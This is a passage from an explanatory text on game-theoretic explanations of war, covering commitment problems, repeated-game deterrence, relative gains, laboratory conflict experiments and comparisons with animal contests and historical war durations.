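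In each case, the side that is weak for the moment has to buy off its rival. It can hand over everything available now, but its promises about the future are limited. Nobody will believe that it will later accept less than it could get by fighting. If A is the side growing stronger, Powell's condition for war is

δ × (A's war payoff next period) − (A's war payoff now) > surplus

The surplus is the total value of the prize minus what A and B could together get by fighting now. Suppose again that δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7, but that war now permanently destroys a fraction of the prize:

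| War destroys | A's war payoff now | A's war payoff next period | B's war payoff now | Shift | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 2.07 | 1 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 1.84 | 2 |

If war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, the shift is larger than the surplus and B attacks. If it destroys 20 per cent, A can credibly offer B enough to keep the peace.

Powell's condition is harder to meet than Fearon's, because Fearon assumes that A can dictate terms in every later period. In the first worked example, if war also cost A 2, A could expect 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from fighting in the second period. If B made the offers, it could keep the other 5, and peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to B, compared with 4 for war. Whether war occurs in that example therefore depends on who will set the later terms as well as on who is growing stronger.

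The two also differ over how easily strategic territory can lead to war. In Fearon's version, even a slight jump in the odds of winning can cause war if the dissatisfied state is already close to fighting and the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this is because the loss from war is one-off, so it becomes trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war instead permanently destroys a fraction d of those benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d). When d is 20 per cent, that is 25 percentage points, which is probably more than most rivers or ridges would add.

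Powell finds a similar mechanism inside states. Suppose two equally strong states would lose 20 per cent of a prize by fighting over it. Both would prefer any peace that gives the first state between 40 and 60 per cent to war. But the first state's ruling faction has only a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if the state makes peace, and a 90 per cent chance if the state fights and wins. The faction in power gets nine-tenths of what the state has, and the other faction gets the rest.

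A peaceful share x is then worth 0.5x to the ruling faction, while war is worth 0.328, so the faction will refuse any share below about 66 per cent, which is more than the other state will concede. The rival faction could prevent the war by promising to share more generously if it came to power, but it cannot make that promise believable.

Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate mechanism, one that can make an armed peace worse than war. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the United States might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment it could choose, though it never started one.

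### How can such a war end in a settlement?

If a commitment problem starts a war, something has to resolve it before the sides can make peace. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) argues that earlier theories could explain how this happens only if one side was destroyed. By its count, 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. If the sides can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see how that problem could have caused the war. Gartzke, who traces war to uncertainty, had raised a similar objection.

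Leventoğlu and Slantchev answer with a model in which war is a series of battles and the sides can negotiate before each one. After any agreement, either side can still launch a surprise attack. Peace therefore holds only if each side expects a failed attack to lead to enough further fighting to deter it from attacking. But both will want to settle at the next opportunity, so neither can credibly threaten to fight for long.

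In the main example, each side has resources of 30 and they dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and carries an 18 per cent chance that one of them will collapse, leaving the other with everything that remains. In a surprise attack, only the victim can collapse. If both sides survive 12 battles, they make peace. By then, the total of their resources and the prize has fallen from 72 to 48.

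Before the twelfth battle, an equal split would give each side 25, but a surprise attack is worth more, about 28.3, because if it fails the sides will make peace before the next battle. After the twelfth battle, an equal split gives each side 24, and a surprise attack is worth slightly less, because if it fails the sides will be too tempted by surprise attacks to make peace again for several more battles.

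Fighting leaves both sides worse off than surrendering at the start would have. Each has 24 after an equal settlement, but would have kept 30 by giving up the prize. They keep fighting because they cannot recover what they have already spent, and each new battle still offers a chance of winning everything.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts in power are not enough to cause war. The size of the shift depends partly on what the sides will do after a surprise attack, so a complete explanation must show why they cannot choose strategies that make it smaller. In a draft of the article, they called such shifts "only necessary but not sufficient" (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006). The shifts can be necessary only for this type of war, since private information or the cost of deterrence can also lead to fighting.

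The example does less to explain why so many wars end in negotiation. If each battle has an 18 per cent chance of causing one side to collapse, both sides survive all 12 battles and can reach a settlement only about 9 per cent of the time. A lower risk of collapse would make a settlement more likely, but it would also reduce the gain from a surprise attack, and that gain is what keeps the sides fighting.

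## Does the prospect of future dealings protect a compromise?

Two sides that will want the same resource again next year have a reason for restraint that one-time opponents lack, because each can threaten to fight next year if the other attacks now. Political scientists use the term "shadow of the future" for the weight that later payoffs have in a present choice, and the discount factor δ measures that weight. A higher δ makes the threat stronger, as long as the victim of an attack can still fight the following year.

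### How the threat works

In a repeated version of the earlier $100 contest, a new $100 appears in every period, without end, and the loser of a fight returns at full strength for the next one. A surprise attack still wins with probability 0.8 and a fight still costs each player $20, so in each period T is 60, R is 50, P is 30 and S is 0.

Each player shares the money until the other attacks, and fights in every period after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A player who attacks gains T − R = $10 now and loses R − P = $20 in every later period, which has a present value of 20δ/(1 − δ). Sharing lasts if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

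δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs the threshold is 10/30, or one third. Players who value next period's dollar at 34 cents or more have no reason to attack.

A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first period and then copies whatever the other player did last. Both strategies can work without a court or a police force, but they require that the players not know when their dealings will end. If the players know which period is the last, they will fight in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since they will fight in the last period anyway, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

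Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, apply the grim trigger to rivals who choose how much to arm. Suppose the resource is worth 100 in each period and decisiveness is 1. Two unarmed sides get 50 each. A side that breaks the agreement with a token force takes almost all of the 100. From then on, each side spends 25 on arms and keeps 25. The threshold is therefore (100 − 50)/(100 − 25), or two thirds. If fighting also destroys a fifth of the resource, the side that cheats gets 80 and each side keeps 20 in later periods, so the threshold falls to a half.

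Less patient sides can still keep a weaker agreement. If δ is 0.5 and fighting destroys nothing, total disarmament fails, but each side can hold its spending to about 2.8 instead of 25. Cheating is less profitable when both sides keep a few weapons, because a cheater can no longer win everything with a token force.

A sudden rise in the value of the resource can also break an agreement. If this period's prize in the surprise-attack contest is $200, attacking brings 160 − 20 = $140, compared with $100 from sharing. The gain from attacking rises from $10 to $40 while the later punishment is unchanged, so sharing holds only if δ is at least two thirds. Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that rivals may respond to such a rise by arming heavily for a while, which keeps the peace but looks like an arms race. Rivals who are patient enough can stay disarmed even then.

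This reasoning implies that states should be good at disarming, because they are few, last a long time, and employ diplomats to find agreements. But the historical record is full of arms races and wars. Bad diplomacy could explain this, since repeated play allows poor outcomes as well as good ones, including peace in odd years and war in even ones. Caro-Burnett and colleagues instead assume that diplomats always find the best arrangement available, then ask what else could prevent disarmament.

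### Patience and hard bargaining

A long future may give each side more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose the two players could divide the $100 only 60–40 or 40–60, and they fight, getting $30 each per period, until one of them accepts the smaller share. Holding out for one more period costs a player $10, but if the rival then gives in, the player gains $20 in every later period.

At a δ of 0.7, waiting is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 21 per cent chance of giving in by the next period. At 0.95, a 3 per cent chance is enough. Two patient players may therefore fight for a long time over an agreement they would both keep.

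Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states need the prospect of future dealings to enforce an agreement, but that it can also encourage them to delay while they bargain over the terms. He suggests that this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories concerned only with enforcement. An uneven agreement is also harder to enforce than an equal one, because the side with the smaller share must be more patient to keep to it. A player who gets only $40 from sharing has a threshold of (60 − 40)/(60 − 30), or two thirds.

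### When a successful attack is final

Now suppose that the winner of a fight removes the loser for good and keeps the whole $100 in every later period. A player who attacks by surprise expects 80 − 20 = $60 in the first period and 0.8 × 100 = $80 in each period after it. Weighting the periods by δ, the attack brings an average per period of

60(1 − δ) + 80δ

Sharing brings a player $50. Attacking brings more at every value of δ, the weight the player gives to the future, so no degree of patience protects the compromise. Patience makes attacking more tempting, because the average payoff from attacking rises from $60 for a player who cares only about today to $78 at a δ of 0.9.

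Fearon's two gunslingers are in this position. Tit-for-tat, like any other strategy that relies on the victim to retaliate, fails here because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on international relations theory, argues that the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once either player can eliminate the other. It is certainly no longer a repeated game, since there can be only one fight. But if we average each payoff over the whole future, the payoffs can still follow the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, T is 78, R is 50, P is 48 and S is 18, so both players would still do better by sharing than by attacking each other.

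But they would do only slightly better. The gap between R and P has shrunk from $20 to $2, because the players pay for the fight once and the winner keeps the prize forever. As δ approaches 1, the cost of the fight becomes trivial and the contest approaches a constant-sum game.

Patience can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. When a fight costs each player $40, attacking a peaceful rival in a single contest brings $40, less than the $50 from sharing. If victory is final, the average from attacking is 40(1 − δ) + 80δ, which exceeds $50 once δ is above 0.25. At a δ of 0.9, a fight would have to cost each player $300 before attacking no longer brought more than sharing.

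Elimination doesn't have to be certain to have this effect. Suppose a fight costs $20 again, and only one fight in ten removes the loser. After a first attack, the players fight in every period until one of them is gone.

| Discount factor δ | Average from attacking | Average from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 52.7 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 46.4 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 45.2 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 51.4 | 50 |

Sharing lasts only if δ is between about 0.42 and 0.98. A very impatient player attacks for the quick gain, while a very patient one accepts the losses from a long series of fights for a better than even chance of owning everything afterwards.

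Caro-Burnett and colleagues reach a similar result. In their model, the winner of a war can pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser, but only in certain randomly occurring periods, and both sides know before they arm whether elimination is possible. If elimination is permanent, greater patience makes unarmed peace harder to sustain, and war becomes unavoidable as δ approaches 1. Patient rivals may cooperate while neither can eliminate the other, but they fight as soon as elimination becomes possible.

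They also arm far more heavily for that war than for an ordinary one. Suppose the resource is worth 100 in each period, war destroys a fifth of the current period's resource, elimination costs 100 and δ is 0.9. In a war that leaves the loser in the contest, each side spends 20 on arms. In a war of elimination, each spends 220, because the winner also gets the resource in all later periods, which is worth 900.

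### Fighting to stop paying for arms

These examples depend partly on the advantage of surprise. If attacking first doesn't improve a player's odds in the $100 contest, a final fight yields an average of 50 − 20(1 − δ) dollars, which is always less than the $50 from sharing. The possibility of elimination then isn't enough to cause a war, unless peace is also expensive.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, the prospect of future dealings can lead a side to fight rather than compromise. The two sides can settle each period's dispute without fighting, but they can't make an enforceable agreement to disarm. A settlement avoids the destruction of war, but both sides have to arm again for the next dispute. A war can change their positions for a long time, and the winner may no longer need arms. A side that cares mainly about the present will therefore settle, but one that cares enough about the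 future may fight, even if both sides know everything about each other and neither has made a mistake.

In a simple illustration, which is not their model, two equal sides dispute a resource worth 100 in each of two periods. Each side must spend 25 on arms in any period when the resource is contested. A war in the first period destroys 40 of that period's resource, and the winner takes the second period's resource unopposed.

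| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle both times | 50 − 25 = 25 | 50 − 25 = 25 | 25 + 25δ |
| Fight at the start | 0.5 × 60 − 25 = 5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 5 + 50δ |

Fighting leaves each side 20 worse off in the first period and 25 better off in the second, so it is better if δ is above 0.8. With a longer future, the sides need less patience to prefer war. If the dispute continued forever and the winner never had to arm again, fighting would be better at any δ above about 0.44.

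Both sides would do better still if they could trust each other to disarm, since each would then get 50 in every period. If they could split the resource safely with arms costing only 10 each, settling would give each side 40 + 40δ and war would give 20 + 50δ, so they would settle at every δ below 1.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas offer this explanation of war as a hypothesis. One weakness is that removing a rival ends the need for arms only if no other rival takes its place. Caro-Burnett and colleagues cite Japan after the atomic bombings as an example of near-permanent elimination. But the United States then armed against the Soviet Union, so its victory over Japan did not bring the savings that the two-sided model assumes.

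Peace can also require more arms than the initial temptation to attack would suggest. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but each must stay strong enough to deter an attack. Buying those arms makes peace less valuable to a state and so makes it more willing to attack, which means its rival needs more arms too.

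Suppose peace without arms is worth 50 to each side and an attack on an unarmed rival is worth 60. Each unit of arms costs its owner 1 and lowers the value of attacking that owner by 3. Each side needs 5 units for peace to be worth as much as an attack, at which point both are worth 45. With about 3.3 units each, an attack would be worth 50, but the cost of the arms would reduce the value of peace to 46.7, so attacking would still be better. This arms spiral can happen even if each side knows what the other wants, whereas the usual account depends on uncertainty about that.

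### Why a side may refuse a gain

Even a profitable agreement can be dangerous if a rival could use its new wealth in a later fight. Scholars of international relations describe this problem as a choice between absolute gains (how much a state gets) and relative gains (how much it gets compared with others). Neoliberal institutionalists, who are more hopeful about cooperation, assume that states care mainly about absolute gains, while structural realists, who expect more conflict, assume that they care largely about relative gains.

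Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that the difference comes from the constraints states face. On this view, a state that only wants to be well off may still worry about a rival's gains if the rival can turn them into military power. Many of the two schools' disagreements then become special cases of a single model.

Suppose A and B each have resources of 100 and are equally likely to win a disputed territory worth 200. A trade agreement would raise A's resources to 130 and B's to 110. If the contest formula determines their new chances from their resources, B's gain of 10 has to be set against its weaker claim to the territory:

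| Decisiveness m | B's chance after the agreement | Change in B's expected winnings | B's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | −8.3 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 41.7% | −16.6 | −6.6 |

B accepts the agreement when m is 1 and refuses it when m is 2, but it does not envy A's wealth in either case. If war were so costly that neither side could use or threaten force over the territory, B would accept in both cases. It would also accept if each side gained 20 from trade, because their chances would stay equal. So concern for relative gains may rule out one set of terms without ruling out cooperation.

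According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, the debate between the two schools confuses an effect with a cause. Following later work by Powell, the essay explains how much a state cares about relative gains by how secure it is, including how easy it would be to attack. The essay also argues that every gain from dividing a good is relative, because a larger share for one side is a smaller share for the other. This is true of the division itself, but each player in the $100 contest also saves the $20 it would have spent on fighting.

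A strong concern for relative gains, whatever its cause, makes the threat of future retaliation less effective. If each player in the original repeated contest subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own, T stays at 60, R falls to 25 and P to 15. The threshold for δ rises from one third to (60 − 25)/(60 − 15), or about 0.78. If each subtracts all of the other's payoff, R and P are both zero, so mutual cooperation is worth no more to the players than mutual defection.

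Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more than two. For example, an agreement that gives A and B 10 each does not improve either's position against the other, but it puts both 10 ahead of C. If A refuses, B may make the agreement with C instead, and A will fall behind both.

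### What makes retaliation possible again?

A compromise regains some protection if the loser of a fight can recover. Suppose the loser in the $100 contest misses a fixed number of periods before returning. After the first attack, the two players fight whenever both are present, and the winner keeps the whole $100 until the loser returns.

| Periods the loser misses | Lowest δ at which sharing lasts |
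|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| One | 0.79 |
| Four | 0.97 |
| All | No value is high enough |

As long as the loser eventually comes back, enough patience protects the compromise. A longer absence gives the attacker more time to enjoy the prize, so the players need to care more about the fights that follow.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues also find that cooperation is easier when a rival can be eliminated only temporarily, especially if doing so is expensive, though the rivals may still need some arms. In other cases their model produces cycles of peace, war and recovery. They give the example of Napoleon, who went into exile on Elba in 1814 and returned to power the next year. Iraq, too, spent a decade rebuilding its forces after the Gulf War of 1991. These cases show that defeated powers can recover, but not that the prospect of their recovery made anyone more cautious beforehand.

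The cost of holding what the loser had can also protect a compromise, particularly if the winner has to keep paying it. Suppose victory is permanent, but occupying the loser's territory costs the winner $50 in every later period. An attacker then expects only 0.8 × 50 = $40 in each of those periods, and sharing lasts if δ is at least 0.5. Patience again protects the compromise because the cost lasts as long as the benefit. A one-time cost is much less effective. To prevent the attack, eliminating the loser would have to cost the winner $350 at a δ of 0.9 and about $3,700 at 0.99.

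Third parties can punish the winner when the victim no longer can. If they made every conquest cost the winner $40 a period, an attacker could expect 0.8 × 60 = $48 in each later period. The threshold for δ would then be five sixths. This works only if the attacker believes that third parties will act. Iraq occupied all of Kuwait in 1990, and a coalition of other states drove it out the following year. The United States intervened partly because it feared Iraq's power over oil supplies. An attacker might not expect the same response to the conquest of a country that mattered less to others.

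An attacker may also have reason to fear its own allies. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin make this argument about groups such as military juntas. If three generals have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and the stronger side always wins, any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. The weaker partner foresees this and refuses to join the attack, so all three stay in power.

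In this case, concern for the future protects the compromise even though elimination is permanent. The protection depends on the generals knowing who would win. If luck also matters, the weakest general may prefer a 40 per cent chance of taking all the power to keeping a quarter of it.

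## What do experiments, wars and animal fights show?

In theory, a longer future should make two rivals more peaceful if the loser of a fight can come back, but may make them fight if the loser can't. History is a poor test of this, because nobody can observe how much a past leader cared about the future. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, discusses one attempt that relied on indirect signs, such as how soon a government faced an election, but doubts that they cleanly measure concern for the future. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the length of the future and pay people according to the results.

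### When losing is final

In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) tested the prediction that rivals who must keep paying for arms may prefer one final fight. They paired 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a pair had a prize of 100 points, and each student paid 30 points for arms. The researchers called settling "split" and fighting "flip" in the instructions to avoid suggesting a war.

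If both students chose to split, each received 50 points minus 30 for arms, or 20 points, in every round of the match. If either chose to flip, they fought, and the computer picked the winner at random. The fight destroyed 30 points of the prize, so after the cost of arms the winner made 40 points in the first round and the loser lost 30. In any later round the winner no longer needed arms and received all 100 points, while the loser received nothing.

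The students knew the chance that a match would continue after each round:

| Chance of another round | Average from splitting | Average from fighting | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Even when a settlement paid four times as much as a fight, students chose to fight 27 per cent of the time. Either student in a pair could start a fight, so about half the pairs fought. When the winner could also gain from later rounds, fighting paid more than settling, and most students chose it. As predicted, students fought more when the game was expected to last longer, although raising the chance of another round from 50 to 75 per cent made no significant difference.

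Thirty-nine of the 72 students fought more often at both longer horizons than in the one-round matches. Five never chose to fight and three always did. Some students may have settled when fighting had the higher payoff because they disliked the risk of losing points. The order of the matches probably does not explain the results, because students fought more in longer matches whether they played the short ones first or last.

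McBride and Skaperdas used the same three probabilities as the economist Pedro Dal Bó had used in an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a longer expected future led to more cooperation. However, Dal Bó's players could punish a partner who had cheated them, while a loser in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment could do nothing.

But the later experiment was not a prisoner's dilemma. The odds were even whoever started the fight, so if fighting or settling was better on average for one student, it was also better for the other. Neither could expect to gain at the expense of a partner who wanted to split. The results therefore show that many people will choose a final fight over an expensive armed peace, but they don't show whether the temptation of a surprise attack would break up a good compromise. The students also couldn't bargain over their shares or agree to spend less on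 arms.

Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014) built on this design in *The Costs of Conflict*. Their subjects first chose how much to spend on arms, then whether to cooperate or fight. In some sessions the damage from a fight was fixed, and in others it grew with the amount of arms. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when more arms meant more damage. This fits Fearon's argument that a more destructive war leaves more room for compromise. It also suggests that experiments with fixed damage may underestimate how often heavily armed rivals would settle.

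### When power is about to shift

Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war, in which a declining side attacks because its rival cannot commit to later restraint. In each pair of students, A proposed how to divide a resource worth $1 per period, and B could accept or fight. A fight cost each of them 20 cents and gave the winner the whole resource for the rest of the match. A had a 30 per cent chance of winning in the first period and a 70 per cent chance after that.

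For 36 students, each match had a 30 per cent chance of continuing after every period. For another 36, the chance was 70 per cent. Fearon's model gives these values for B at the start:

| Chance of another period | Fighting at once | Best peace A can offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.80 | $1.07 |
| 70% | $2.13 | $1.56 |

With the short horizon, B should accept a first offer of about 73 cents or more, but with the long horizon B should refuse even the whole dollar, because A will later take so much.

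Each student played every other student in the session, and then they all repeated the series. In the first series, B refused a little over half of the first offers at either horizon. In the second, B refused 51 per cent with the short horizon and 63 per cent with the long one. That difference is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce one at least as large about 8 per cent of the time. For offers of 70 cents or more, B refused 35 per cent with the short horizon and 61 per cent with the long one, a wider gap that is much less likely to be due to chance.

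Many of the refusals at the short horizon made sense. The average offer in the second series was only 63 cents, so B could often expect more from fighting. Even an offer of 70 cents was slightly too low. At the long horizon, the students were more peaceful than the model predicts. They accepted 37 per cent of first offers, although fighting would have earned them more on average.

The students seem to have moved closer to the model's predictions with experience. Tingley looked for the same effect in a game theory class, using the long horizon. Students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 per cent more likely to refuse a first offer than those who had not. But the margin of error ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more likely, so the lecture may have had no effect.

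Another experiment, reported in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), compared the two main explanations of war between rational states, commitment problems and private information. A commitment problem sharply increased fighting, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports Powell's view that many wars don't depend on secrets. But the shift in power may already have given the players enough reason to fight, so the result does not show how much secrets matter when power is stable.

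The economist Marie Claire Villeval and co-authors studied a different kind of change, in which the prize grows or shrinks. Their experiment draws on "Thucydides's Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to go to war. Players could keep the status quo or challenge a rival while their economic prospects were declining, constant or improving. They fought most when prospects were declining and least when improving.

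Grossman and Mendoza's model can predict the reverse, because in it people near starvation compete harder when they expect better times. The students were not near starvation, so the experiment doesn't refute that model. Villeval and co-authors attribute their result to the psychological toll of conflict and to reciprocity, the tendency to return good or bad treatment. Most rational-choice models of war include neither.

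### When the loser comes back

In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) studied a "total conquest" game in which two players start each period afresh with equal points, which they can keep as income or spend on fighting. If neither spends anything, both keep all their points. Otherwise they fight, and a player who spends twice as much as the other is twice as likely to win. The winner then decides how many of the loser's remaining points to take.

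Suppose each player starts with 100 points. If they care only about their own average earnings, each should spend 50, and the winner should take everything the loser has left. Each would then average 50 points, when they could both have kept 100.

In the experiment, 76 students played ten periods against changing opponents and ten against the same opponent. Against changing opponents, they fought even harder than the theory predicts. They spent 52 per cent of their points on fighting in the first period and 72 per cent in the tenth. Winners took 98 per cent of what losers had left. On average, students ended a period with 37 per cent of what they would have had in peace, and only 0.3 per cent of periods passed without a fight.

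Spending rose because students who had been less likely to win spent more in the next period, but those who had been more likely to win didn't spend less. Risk aversion may also explain part of the high spending, since a player who fears a large loss has more reason to buy better odds.

Lacomba and colleagues also compared a winner-take-all rule with a sharing rule. In theory, risk-neutral players should put in the same effort under both. But students spent 69 per cent of their points on fighting when the winner automatically took everything, and 58 per cent when both players received a share in proportion to their spending. So a winner-take-all rule can itself increase fighting, even when the players don't expect to meet again.

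Against a fixed opponent, average spending fell to 38 per cent, but the pairs split into two groups. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful period and spent about 55 per cent of their points on fighting. The other 13 were all at peace by the fourth period and stayed so until the last, when some players attacked. Those final attacks fit the theory of games with a known end, but the theory also implies fighting in every earlier period.

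Five of the peaceful pairs never fought before the end. The other eight made peace after fighting, and in each case one player had first spent nothing on fighting, which left that player defenceless. Peace followed in the next period 44 per cent of the time when the opponent took relatively little, but only 6 per cent of the time when the opponent took more. These figures are rough because they come from just 33 cases.

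Players in this game could risk such a gesture because at worst they would lose one period's points and start the next with a full supply. If the winner could have removed the loser for good, a single gesture that the other player didn't return would have ended the game.

Repeated meetings do not always bring peace, even when losers can return. Lacomba and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Yvonne Durham and others on Hirshleifer's model of conflict. The results broadly supported his predictions, including the paradox of power, but gave little evidence that playing the same opponent repeatedly led to lasting peace. Lacomba and colleagues suggest that this may be because Durham's game had no completely peaceful outcome for the players to agree on.

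### When the loser can spoil the prize

Conquest is worth less if the loser can destroy what the winner wants. Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells as a coalition drove them out. Lacomba and colleagues tested this with two more versions of their game. In "scorched earth", which 64 students played, the loser chooses how much of its remaining points to destroy before the winner decides how much to take. In "resistance", which 66 students played, the winner announces how much it will take, and the loser can then respond.

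Selfish players should behave in much the same way in all three versions. A loser who expects to keep any of its points gains nothing by destroying them, so the winner should ignore the threat. Against changing opponents, the students behaved differently:

| Version | Points spent on fighting | Share winners chose to take | Share losers destroyed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total conquest | 63% | 98% | Not possible | 37% |
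| Scorched earth | 57% | 93% | 35% | 34% |
| Resistance | 46% | 65% | 25% | 47% |

(The table gives spending and earnings as a share of each player's starting points.)

In the resistance version, the more the winner took, the more the loser destroyed. When winners tried to take about 88 per cent, losers destroyed 57 per cent on average. Many winners therefore asked for less, and players had less reason to fight in the first place. In the scorched earth version, losers destroyed points without knowing what the winner would do, and winners still took nearly everything that was left. Winning became less profitable, but players earned no more than in total conquest.

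The students' anger may have made the threat of resistance believable. They destroyed more in response to a greedy demand they had seen than to one they only expected. But destruction didn't help students who kept the same opponent make peace. Lasting peace was about equally common in all three versions, with 13 of 38 pairs reaching it in total conquest, 10 of 32 in scorched earth and 14 of 33 in resistance.

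In an experiment by Abbink (2019), two players could each buy weapons in every round, and the player with more could pay to strike. A strike destroyed nearly all of the victim's ability to earn and left the victim unable to strike back. A balance of power helped keep the peace. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not necessarily stop them from buying weapons.

Hiding the weapons also strengthened deterrence, probably because players who couldn't see a rival's arsenal couldn't be sure of having more. In Fearon's models, however, secrecy about strength makes war more likely. The results may differ because Fearon's states use information about a rival's strength to choose a demand the rival will accept, while players in Abbink's game could use it to choose a safe moment to strike.

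Other experiments have studied whether players can reach a deal before they fight. Lacomba and colleagues describe one by Erik Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta in which players could offer each other payments. The offers significantly reduced conflict, even when they were not binding. In another, by Klaus Abbink and Jordi Brandts, players bargained over political autonomy and sometimes fought expensive struggles because their emotions kept them from agreeing.

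Almost all the players whose results are reported here were students, and most earned less than $40. For them, elimination meant getting nothing for the rest of a short match. The theories depend on how players rank the outcomes, so small stakes are enough to test whether people respond to those rankings as predicted. But the results are weaker evidence of how a government would act if defeat meant its destruction. Tingley suggests that people with relevant experience, such as military officers, might also behave differently from students.

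### When do animals stop fighting?

Animals compete for food, territory and mates, but most of their contests end without serious injury. In *What Determines the Duration of War?*, Briffa (2014) explains that deaths are relatively rare and that many animals settle disputes with signals or a harmless trial of strength. The weaker animal usually gives up well before the stronger one kills it. Biologists explain this restraint with the hawk-dove game, in which the harm from a fight can exceed the value of the resource.

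A weaker animal would do best to leave a fight as soon as it knew it was weaker. To know this, it has to compare its own strength with its rival's, which biologists call mutual assessment. But an animal may instead use self-assessment, fighting until it reaches the limit of what it can bear without learning anything about its rival.

The length of a contest is a clue to whether animals are comparing their own strength with their opponent's, which is called mutual assessment. If they are, a strong loser should hold out longer, while a strong winner should end the contest sooner by making its advantage obvious. If contests last longer when either animal is stronger, mutual assessment is unlikely. The results can also depend on how researchers measure strength. In sea anemones, body size and weapon size both affect which animal wins, but only weapon size affects how long the contest lasts.

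When animals fight in groups, their tactics can affect how decisive a numerical advantage is. If the larger group holds its extra members in reserve until it needs them, its advantage grows in proportion to its numbers. If all its members attack at once and each enemy faces several opponents, its advantage grows with the square of its numbers, so an ant colony with twice as many fighters could be four times as strong. Switching from the first tactic to the second is loosely like raising decisiveness from 1 to 2 in the contest formula.

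Hall and colleagues used simulations to study how two animals that meet repeatedly might resolve their conflict. In their version of the hawk-dove game, one animal may be more likely to win, and fighting harms the winner as well as the loser. They found that sharing is stable only if fighting does little harm and the animals are about equally strong. In most other cases the stable result is dominance, in which one animal gives way and the other takes the resource.

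An example shows why sharing needs both conditions. Suppose the resource is worth 100 at each meeting, and a fight reduces the winner's total by 10 and the loser's by 40.

- Two equal animals average 25 each if they fight and get 50 each if they share. If one tries to take everything, the other does better by fighting back, for an average of 25, than by getting nothing. The threat of retaliation is therefore believable.
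- If the loser's cost rises to 200, two equal animals average −55 from fighting. Neither has reason to fight back, so nothing protects an equal share.
- If the original costs apply but one animal wins 80 per cent of fights, the weaker one averages −14 from fighting. It does better to retreat, and the stronger animal can take all 100.

When animals can't judge each other's strength without fighting, the most successful strategies in the simulations begin with a limited period of assessment. The animals then settle into a stable relationship and avoid further fights. How long this takes depends on how harmful fighting is and how much the animals differ in strength. Fighting can therefore help rivals reach a settlement by revealing who is stronger, as theories of private information suggest. But these results come from a model in which neither animal's strength changes over time.

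An animal has less reason to hold back if losing means it will never reproduce. In some species of fig wasp, wingless males can mate only inside the fig where they hatched, and they often fight to the death. A male that retreats may survive but have no other chance to mate. He is in a similar position to the town that will run out of water if it accepts defeat.

### How do wars end?

Briffa compared wars with animal contests by applying the same test of assessment to 44 wars between 1823 and 2003. Each war was between two states and had a clear winner. The measures of power included population, energy use, the number of soldiers and an index combining several kinds of strength.

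Wars lasted longer when either the winner or the loser was more powerful. The winner's power was as closely related to the length of the war as the loser's, unlike in most animal contests. Briffa concludes that the wars ended through attrition, with no sign that the sides were comparing their strength. This counts against the theory that states fight until they agree on who is stronger, and fits Powell's view that long wars need some other explanation.

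But Briffa's sample left out wars that ended in stalemate or involved coalitions. A war in which two states learned that neither could win and then agreed to a draw would not appear, so the sample may miss some of the best examples of states learning from a war and then settling. The measures of power also date from the year each state entered the war, so they don't capture what the sides learned or how their strength changed.

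Briffa also notes that the losing state usually survives in some form, though it may lose territory or have to accept changes to its government. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count about 36 per cent of wars between states as ending in total military victory. Elimination must be rarer, because even a totally defeated state may recover. Germany and Japan lost completely in 1945 and later became leading economic powers.

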